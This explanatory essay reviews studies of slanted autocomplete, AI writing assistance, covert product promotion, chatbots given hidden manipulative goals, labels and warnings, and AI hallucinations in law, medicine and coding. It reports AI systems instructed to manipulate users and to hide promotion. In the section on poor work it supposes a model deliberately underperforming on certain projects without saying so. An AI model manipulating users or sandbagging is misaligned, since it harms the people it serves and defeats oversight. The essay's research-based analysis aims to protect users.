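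For *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues surveyed 220 people about deceptive answers from ChatGPT and interviewed 12 of them. They studied "banal" deception, meaning false or misleading information given without intent to deceive, and deliberately excluded intentional deception. Respondents most often reported oversimplified answers (54%) and outdated ones (42%). The other choices were factual inaccuracies, misleading implications and fabricated stories. In the interviews, people said they became more cautious after such answers, though some came to trust ChatGPT more as they discovered its advantages. These are mostly complaints about wrong output, and the survey had no option for answers that someone had steered for their own benefit, so it can't show how many users had ever suspected one.

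Researchers have learned more by steering answers themselves and seeing who noticed.

### Autocomplete with an opinion

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues did this with autocomplete, which suggests the next words as a person types. They published two experiments with 2,582 people in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

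In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardized testing. Some wrote unaided. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favor testing, and could accept them with the tab key. A third group read a list of the same arguments before writing. Everyone then gave their opinion of testing, among unrelated questions meant to disguise the study's purpose.

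On a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), people who had the slanted autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote unaided. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so the information in the suggestions can't explain the whole shift. About 30% of autocomplete users accepted none of the suggested words, but their opinions shifted too. This is surprising, because one would expect the people who refused pro-testing suggestions to be the ones who disliked testing.

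The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This time the suggestions came from GPT-4. People who saw them shifted toward the suggestions' slant, while the control group did not shift. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterward. Neither approach significantly reduced the shift, a result their colleague Mor Naaman described in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

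About three-quarters of participants who had AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, and most denied that it had influenced them.

Williams-Ceci offers three possible explanations for the shift. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from what they have written, or find one side's arguments easier to recall. None of these requires the writer to trust the AI, which could be why a warning had so little effect. Even a suspicious person finds it harder to discount an argument she has just typed than one from someone else.

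The evidence that the warnings failed is weaker than the evidence that opinions shifted. With 1,097 people divided among several groups and four topics, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the warnings. It also measured opinions only shortly after the writing, so nobody knows how long the shift lasts. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an earlier experiment that also found a shift. More than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, and those with a slanted assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant.

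### Knowing about a slant and accepting it

People may also notice a slant and decide to accept it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from the person's rating, notes or text, and the person could edit it until it reflected their opinion. Nobody had told the models to slant the text, so the output was not malicious.

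Writers edited only 23% of the AI versions and preferred them to their own paragraphs in 63% of cases. But readers who didn't know which version they were reading judged the writers to be more politically extreme from the AI versions, by 4.5 points out of 100, and more confident, by 7.8 points. Writers were happy to seem more confident, but most did not want to seem more extreme. Asked how acceptable it would be for AI to make their political views seem more extreme, they answered 35 out of 100 on average.

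In a second study with 669 people, some had to acknowledge a pop-up message before editing and again before choosing a version. One message was "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme." The messages had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI version or preferred it.

These people were not necessarily careless. They also rated the acceptability of AI making their writing clearer at 81 out of 100. Someone who understands the warning that a text makes her sound a little too fierce may still accept that in exchange for a better explanation of her view than she could write herself.

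Companies face the same trade-off. When Röttger and colleagues had software pick the draft that exaggerated the writer's position least, exaggeration fell by about 55%, but people preferred the AI version in only 49% of cases, down from 59%. Part of the harm also falls on readers, who had no say in it. In a later study, AI versions that differed greatly from the writer's own paragraph moved readers' opinions about three points further than human writing did, while versions that differed little were not clearly more persuasive than human writing.

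### Advertising inside the answer

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied Joan's worry, that somebody had paid for the recommendation, in an experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a catalog of about 5,500, using either a search engine or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly and randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

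Afterward, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had promoted. The last column shows the average share of the books they named that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias were counted as zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| **Search engine, sponsored books first** | 22.4% | 2.9% |
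| **Chatbot, sponsored books first** | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| **Chatbot told to persuade** | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| **Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels** | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| **Chatbot told to persuade and hide it** | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The warning and labels together lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 points, which could easily be chance. The comparison is also not perfectly controlled, because the labeled version ran a few weeks after the unlabeled one. In some conversations, the models presented sponsorship as a sign of a book's quality.

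The models rarely invented anything in these conversations, so a fact-checker would have found little to object to. They praised the sponsored books, but the tactics most closely associated with success were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly. A user who checked every statement about the book she chose would not learn what the chatbot had left out about the others.

It is hard to say how much harm this did. Sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse than the others on average, whereas real advertisers would promote whatever earns them the most. Participants turned down a dollar to keep their book about as often whether or not the chatbot had promoted it. After learning about the promotion, only a net 5% or so of those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot switched to taking the dollar.

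Hiding the promotion made it less effective. A chatbot told only to persuade led users to choose sponsored books about 41 points more often than random choice would, while one also told to hide the promotion gained about 21 points. A seller who fears exposure may therefore have to accept about half the influence. If so, a few suspicious customers could protect many others who would never notice the promotion.

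### Agents told to manipulate

Some experiments include options that are plainly bad for the user, which makes the harm easier to see. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary decisions about money or personal conflicts. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that did not exist or was more than the person needed. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI agent and rated them again.

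People shifted to a harmful option in about 60% of the financial cases when the agent had a hidden aim, and in roughly 30% when it was neutral (the paper gives both 28.3% and 35.8%). For personal conflicts, the figures were about 42% and 13%. Giving the agent a list of established psychological tactics had no clear further effect on these choices, so a manipulator may not need much expertise.

Most participants found the manipulative agents helpful. In the financial cases, 13% of those who talked to the simpler agent mentioned signs of a hidden motive, as did 29% of those whose agent had the list of tactics. Nobody had asked them about motives, so others may have had suspicions they didn't write down. People who trusted AI more also tended to make more harmful financial choices. This is consistent with suspicion protecting people, but the association could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

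Watching for manipulative tactics, such as false urgency or appeals to guilt, may not protect a suspicious user. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments at Google DeepMind in which 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India discussed public policy, finance or health with Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it in one version to use manipulative tactics and in another not to deceive anyone. The model could change people's beliefs and behavior, though the effects differed between topics and countries. But how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well it succeeded, so a conversation with few warning signs was not reliably safe.

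### Naming the author and naming the motive

One common proposal is to label AI-written text. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message in favor of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote every message, but some people were told the author was an expert AI model, some were told it was a human expert, and others saw no label. The messages raised support by almost ten points out of 100 on average. The effect differed by 0.1 points between people who saw the AI label and people who saw no label, although nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it.

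Earlier findings were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes one experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written. In another, people thought less of an AI adviser's competence but were just as willing to use its advice. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that disclosing AI authorship tends to change how people rate content more readily than what they choose or share.

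It makes sense that such labels do little against persuasion, because knowing that an AI wrote a message gives the reader no reason to suspect an ulterior motive, whether the AI's or someone else's. The messages in this experiment were also based on evidence, and the researchers had corrected factual errors in them, so a reader who ignored the label was not making a mistake.

Warnings about motive have had better results. For *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Reed Orchinik and David Rand had 3,208 Americans talk about politics with an LLM that was secretly trying to change their minds. Some first read a warning that LLMs can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasize one side of an issue. In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and in the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions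 with Grok 4.5.

Without a warning, people moved an average of about eight points out of 100 toward the LLM's position. Across both experiments, warnings cut this movement by about 48% (margin of error 37% to 60%). The true protection could be greater, because the LLM nearly always argued against the person's first answer, and people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the second time anyway. If part of the eight points was this drift, the warnings removed more than half of the persuasion. The benefit was small in absolute terms, about two points on the 100-point scale by the researchers' pooled estimate.

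Telling people which way the LLM would argue was not clearly better than giving them the general warning. Users may therefore not need to know which way an answer is slanted, as long as they consider that it could be.

An exercise may also help protect users. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who had played the part of an LLM in training were less likely to give in to a persuasive AI afterward. If half of a group without the exercise gave in, the result implies that about 37% of a group with it would. The evidence is thin, since the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045).

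A warning worked in these political conversations, but it failed for autocomplete and did little for books. The reason may be that people arguing with an LLM about housing already had a view to fall back on and could see they were in an argument. Someone choosing among thousands of novels has no such view to defend, and someone typing with autocomplete may not feel that she is in an argument. No experiment has tried the same warning in all three settings, so this explanation is a guess.

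### Poor work that looks like ordinary failure

A model might also work below its ability without anyone telling it to. Suppose training has left a model with goals that conflict with one kind of project. It completes only 12 of 100 hard coding tasks for those projects, but 20 of 100 equally hard tasks for other projects.

In this hypothetical case, the quality of the work depends on what it is for. If the model's replies never mention the difference, the case is therefore closer to malicious output than to a mistake. An open refusal would at least let the customer look for help elsewhere.

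Suspicion would do little to help a customer who had one disappointing result. The model would fail at most tasks whatever the project, so each failure would look normal. Only someone who compared many matched tasks would see the difference between projects, which an ordinary user can't do.

### Why aimed errors do more harm

The cost formula for wrong answers assumes that nobody chooses which answers will be bad. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 answers are bad, and that users check 600 answers and catch 70% of the bad ones they check. If the bad answers fall at random, users check about 12 of them and catch about eight. They adopt the remaining 12 or so of the 20.

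Now suppose somebody places all 20 errors where users don't check, so users adopt every one. If that person also picks questions on which a bad answer does ten times the average harm, the total harm is about 17 times as great as with random errors, even though the error rate is 2% in both cases.

An average can mislead an individual user even more. Suppose one question in 200 is about pensions, and the company running the chatbot slants every answer to those questions. Only 0.5% of the chatbot's answers are slanted, but a man choosing a pension gets a slanted answer every time he asks about one. If he has checked 250 of its answers about cooking and travel and found them all correct, he has learned nothing about this risk. He has probably become easier to mislead, because people are more easily persuaded by an adviser with a good record.

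Unintentional errors also cluster in some subjects, but they stay there when users begin to check. Someone manipulating the answers can switch to another subject, or replace false statements with true ones that leave something out. Checks then become less effective as well as less frequent.

Deliberate errors can also all push in the same direction, whereas random ones tend to cancel out. If a chatbot makes random mistakes about two candidates, some will help one and some the other. Naaman told Science News that to change the result of an election, "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania".

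Someone who steers a chatbot's answers can't always know which users will check them. If a slant reaches millions of people, only one of them has to notice it and tell the others, which is roughly what happened when Grok looked up Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own. A slant aimed at a few people is harder to discover but reaches only those few.

### When suspicion is worth having

Suspicion helps most when it leads to a test that the person steering the answer can't influence. Joan could compare the ingredients on two bottles, and neither the chatbot nor anyone paying for its recommendations controlled the labels. In a real shop, a quick search would also expose a nonexistent product, like some of those in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues. A search would help less with a product that exists but is more than the customer needs.

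When an answer is slanted by what it leaves out, a better test is to look at the alternatives somewhere else, for example by browsing the books in a catalog before asking a chatbot about them. Similarly, Naaman uses AI in his writing only after he has put down his own thoughts, so that he knows the original idea was his. Neither method requires the user to detect a slant, which the people in these experiments were very bad at doing.

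Users who suspect every answer also benefit less from the honest ones, which are the majority. Suppose that 95 of 100 political conversations with chatbots are honest and leave people eight points closer to a well-informed view, while five are steered and leave them eight points further away. A warning that halved the effect of every conversation would prevent 20 points of harm but lose 380 points of benefit. It would be worthwhile only if a point of harm were at least 19 times as serious as the loss of a point of benefit.

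Orchinik and Rand did not test whether their warning also weakened honest persuasion, such as talking someone out of a conspiracy theory. Among the people they warned, general trust in AI fell by less than one point on a 100-point scale, a drop that could be due to chance. That is mildly reassuring, but general trust poorly predicts what people do with a particular answer.

If Joan had been wrong about the advertisement, she would still have gone home with a cheaper syrup that worked just as well. But a patient who skips a medicine she needs because she wrongly suspects that a drug company paid for the recommendation could be seriously harmed.

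## Do groups that expect errors suffer less harm in practice?

Lawyers, doctors and programmers have had more warnings about AI's mistakes than most people. If expecting errors protects people, these professionals should accept fewer wrong answers than others who use the same tools. This is hard to check, because the evidence is court decisions in one profession, test scores in another and flaws in short programs in the third. But the evidence gives some idea of why people who know that chatbots make mistakes still accept wrong answers.

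### Invented cases in court

In 2023, two lawyers gave a federal court in Manhattan a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up, and the judge sanctioned them. The story got wide publicity, and in *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) recalls hoping it would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake, a hope he now calls naive.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court addressed material that AI had invented. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

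The United States has the most entries. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 on October 12, with 885 involving people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The proportions had hardly changed since June, when UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) put them at about 60% and 40%. Entries involving American lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by October 12.

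The number of lawyers caught citing invented cases grew enormously after the profession had heard about the problem, but that doesn't show the warnings failed.

### The missing denominator

Suppose lawyers used AI for 10,000 filings one year, and 20 of these contained invented cases. The next year they used it for 200,000 filings, and 200 contained invented cases. The number of filings with invented cases would be ten times as high, although each filing was half as likely to contain one.

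Nobody knows how many filings lawyers write with AI, so we can't calculate what share of them are bad or tell whether lawyers are becoming more careful. The number has surely grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Charlotin also started his database only in April 2025, and he may have found new decisions more easily than old ones.

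The comparison between lawyers and people representing themselves has the same problem. If lawyers write 90% of all filings, a filing by someone without a lawyer would be about 14 times as likely as a lawyer's to end up in the American part of the database. Even that difference would not prove that lawyers' expectations protect them, because lawyers also have legal training and paid research tools, and they can lose their licenses.

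Fortune (2026) cites Charlotin's database and a study of hallucinations in biomedical research to argue that experts are no less likely than other people to be fooled. A list of experts' mistakes can't show this without a count of the AI errors they caught.

### Fewer invented cases, or subtler ones?

Robert reports that the number of cases Charlotin logged fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to November 23. The latest figures will probably grow as Charlotin finds more decisions, so the decline may be smaller than it looks.

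Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. If he is right, AI is giving lawyers invented cases less often, and we can't infer from the decline how much lawyers doubt what they receive.

The mistakes may also be getting harder to find. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court, which observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotes or false statements of law. Anyone can look up whether a case exists, and Hicks describes a free tool that does it, but finding out whether a real case supports the argument takes careful reading. Hicks also describes research in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client didn't need to. A judge who reads such a brief will probably think the lawyer did a poor job, and the case will never enter the database.

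The database includes only cases that somebody caught. When a judge notices an invented precedent and disregards it, the harm is mostly wasted time and any consequences for the person who cited it. An invented precedent that nobody notices could help decide a lawsuit. Charlotin states that the database does not track all fake citations, which are necessarily more numerous. He told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered". That is a fair opinion about the cases courts have caught, but the database can't show how many they have missed.

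The entries also vary in seriousness. Vaquill found that 116 of the 587 entries involving American lawyers recorded a professional sanction and 158 recorded a sum of money, with a median of $3,000. Others record only a warning.

### Why lawyers who know better don't check

Some of the people in the database did not expect errors. Michael Cohen, once Donald Trump's lawyer, said he had thought Google's chatbot Bard was a "super-charged search engine" and had not known it could invent cases. Expecting errors might have prevented his mistake. But his attorney put the three invented cases in a court filing after a misunderstanding about who was supposed to check them. Someone who thinks a colleague has already checked the cases has little reason to check them again, even if she distrusts chatbots.

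Other people knew that chatbots could be wrong, and more warnings would probably not have helped at least one of them. Scientific American describes an Alabama lawyer who learned that he had cited a made-up precedent and promised not to do it again. One of the judges noted that he then cited more nonexistent cases "at the end of the very next sentence".

A lawyer who distrusts ChatGPT may still trust another product that makes the same mistakes. An Australian lawyer submitted a list of cases from an AI research feature in his legal software, and no one at his firm, including him, had checked it. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100 suspected or confirmed incidents by late October. A senior prosecutor there cited an invented case to the High Court. According to the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), the Guardian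 understood that the case came from an AI answer in an internet search. People who know that chatbots invent things may not expect a search engine to do the same.

Sometimes the person harmed by AI errors never used AI. Karlen, an American who represented himself on appeal, hired an online consultant, supposedly a lawyer, to write his brief cheaply. The consultant used AI, and at least 22 of the 24 cases cited in the brief were invented. The court dismissed the appeal and ordered Karlen to pay $10,000. His expectations about chatbots made no difference, because he thought he was paying for a lawyer's work.

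Penalties also affect whether people check for errors. Suppose a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour and looking up a citation takes her two minutes, so each check costs $10. If an invented case always led to a $3,000 penalty, checking every citation would be worthwhile whenever more than one in 300 was false. If courts penalized only one invented case in 100, the threshold would rise to one in three. A lawyer could therefore expect many errors and still skip the check because she expects nobody to notice.

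In court this is a bad bet, because the opposing lawyer has a strong reason to look up the cases cited against them. The calculation also leaves out the client, who may lose the lawsuit even if no one fines the lawyer.

### Physicians who had learned to doubt

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) measured how much errors planted in ChatGPT's recommendations lowered physicians' scores. The 44 physicians had taken an AI course that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wanted. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician.

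For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| **Score for diagnostic reasoning** | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| **First-choice diagnosis correct** | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the second group's reasoning scores were 14 points lower. Both groups received sound advice on the other three cases. If they did equally well on those, the second group would have scored about 28 points lower on the three cases with faulty advice.

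However, Qazi and colleagues compared physicians who got bad advice with physicians who got good advice, rather than with physicians who got none. Suppose a physician would score 85% on a case with good advice and 57% with bad advice. If she would also have scored 57% on her own, the bad advice deprived her of help but didn't mislead her. If she would have scored 80% on her own, it misled her and lowered her score by 23 points. The trial can't distinguish these possibilities, so it doesn't show how much harm the physicians would have avoided by ignoring ChatGPT.

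A follow-up trial suggests that trained physicians can do better when they know which advice to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three. Some also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on three LLMs from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9.

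The traffic light probably helped more than the benchmark figure, because a physician can't tell from an average which three of six recommendations are wrong. But this is a guess, since the same physicians saw both.

Medical knowledge also helps. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

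All the participants had seen the same ten correct suggestions, so they had the same reason to trust the system. The experienced ones may have been more suspicious of it, but they could also see more in the picture, and expecting mistakes is of little use to someone who can't recognize them.

These figures all come from tests. In a hospital, a later scan might reveal a wrong diagnosis, or nobody might ever discover it. No opposing lawyer checks the doctor's notes for fabrications, so a low number of known AI errors in medicine would be weak evidence that doctors catch them.

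### When the chatbot is right and the patient is not

For patients, trusting a chatbot too much may be the smaller problem. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 British adults to imagine having certain symptoms, name the medical conditions that might be causing them and decide what care they needed. Some had to use one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while others used whatever they would at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites. Doctors had listed the relevant conditions for each of the ten scenarios.

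| | Named at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| **LLM given the whole scenario** | 94.9% |
| **LLM in conversation with a participant** | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| **Participant's final answer** | Under 34.5% |

If people can get the same answers from an LLM that is nearly always right, they should trust it more, so the drop from 94.9% to 34.5% does not measure misplaced trust.

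Poor communication accounts for most of the first drop. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned any further symptoms. A person with gallstones, for example, might say that her stomach hurts without saying where or how badly, because she doesn't know which details matter. A doctor would ask her for those details.

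Doubt doesn't fix this and can make it worse. One participant appears to have deliberately withheld information to test the model's suggestions later. This is a sensible way to catch made-up answers, but it also gives a reliable model less information to work with.

The second drop looks like underreliance. On average, the LLMs named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations. Participants must have left it out of their final answer in roughly half of those, or more if some thought of a relevant condition themselves.

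But participants chose among the LLMs' suggestions only slightly better than chance. The LLMs suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' lists. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the lists. They passed over good suggestions and accepted bad ones, so they needed a way to tell the two apart, and neither more trust nor less would have helped them much.

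Misplaced trust played some part, though the study gives no figure for it. Two participants seem to have relied on the model's humanlike manner, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". In another pair of conversations, participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in this scenario meant bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A real patient who trusted the second reply could have died. That reply was wrong partly because the second participant, unlike the first, hadn't mentioned that the headache came on suddenly.

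On their own, the LLMs chose the right care, such as staying home or calling an ambulance, only 56.3% of the time. Participants who used them were right less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as those who didn't, so the LLMs neither helped nor harmed people's choice of care on average. But participants without an LLM had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those who used one.

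Bean and colleagues ran the experiment in 2024, and newer models may be better at asking for the missing details. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that a consultation can go wrong before anyone has identified the patient's problem. Its experiments compare models with and without a short instruction about this first stage. If such an instruction works, it would help patients whether or not they trust the chatbot.

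### Programmers who distrust the code

An early experiment seems to show that distrusting an AI assistant helps programmers avoid security flaws. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant, built on OpenAI's Codex model, wrote less secure code than those without it and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Among those with the assistant, people who trusted it less and put more work into wording their requests wrote code with fewer security flaws.

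People who trusted the assistant less may have written more secure code because distrust made them careful, but skill could also explain the result. A programmer who understands encryption will recognize a poor suggestion, trust the assistant less because of it, and write more secure code anyway. Perry and colleagues didn't assign people to trust or distrust the assistant, so their study can't show which explanation is right. They also counted flaws in short programs, which nobody tried to break into, and the model they tested, Codex, is now very old.

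Later evidence shows that people often don't check AI output even when they distrust it. In a survey published in January 2026 by Sonar, a company that sells software for checking code, 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly. Only 48% said they always checked it before committing it (adding it to the project's recorded history). So at least 48% did not fully trust the code but sometimes committed it unchecked.

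Sonar benefits from this finding, which sounds worse than it is. Hardly any programmer fully trusts anyone's code, and "always" is a strict standard. Committed code may also go through automated tests and a colleague's review before it reaches a customer. The survey covered programmers' habits but did not count the flaws that got through, so it is not evidence about harm.

Programmers' answers to Stack Overflow suggest that how easily they can test the code probably matters more than how much they distrust it. If a program adds up a bill wrongly, someone will notice the first time they try it. But a program that stores passwords insecurely works normally until somebody steals them, so programmers won't discover the flaw through ordinary use. They may therefore be well protected against the first kind of mistake and badly protected against the second, even though their expectations about AI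 are the same in both cases.

### A report with invented sources

In October 2025, the Associated Press reported that the consulting firm Deloitte would refund part of the 440,000 Australian dollars the Australian government had paid it to review automated penalties in the welfare system. Deloitte's report contained an invented quotation from a court judgment and cited academic papers that did not exist. A revised version disclosed that the writers had used a generative AI system.

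Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, found the errors. The first he noticed was a book that the report attributed to a law professor at his university. He had never heard of the book, and its subject was outside her field. Deloitte and the government had both missed the error before publication, and a reader who didn't know the professor's work would probably have missed it too.

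Someone at Deloitte probably knew that AI invents references. The writers were probably in a hurry, or each person who handled the report assumed that someone else had checked the footnotes. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes research on service workers who didn't check AI-generated content, mainly because no one was paying attention to the errors. A business that sells its staff's time also has a strong reason to skip checks that use up the hours AI saves.

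One report can't show how often this happens. That would require knowing how many consulting reports were written with AI, how many invented references staff removed before publication, and how many remain in reports that no expert has read closely. The harm is also unclear. The government department said the recommendations had not changed, so the false references may have supported conclusions that the consultants would have reached without them. If so, the false references damaged confidence in the report more than they damaged the policy.

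### Counting mistakes is not counting harm

User reports could also provide evidence, but they have the same gaps. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots on Reddit. The most common complaints were about validity and reliability, which include false answers. But like the mistakes due to AI that 56% of employees reported, these complaints cover only the problems people noticed. People who expect errors may notice and report more of them, so a careful group could look worse off than a careless one.

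Even a complete count of wrong answers would be a poor measure of harm, because the same answer can be safe for one person and dangerous for another. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues had an AI model rate the safety of chatbots' advice on health and money. The model rated the advice about 5 out of 7 when it had no information about the user, and about 3 when it had a profile of a highly vulnerable user. The researchers did not validate these ratings against a large set of human judgments, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

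In one of their examples, someone asks how to get in shape for a big event, and the chatbot recommends eating somewhat less and exercising several times a week. This is reasonable advice for a healthy 27-year-old runner, but it could be very harmful to a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia. Even if she expects chatbots to make mistakes and checks every sentence of the answer, she might find nothing wrong with it.
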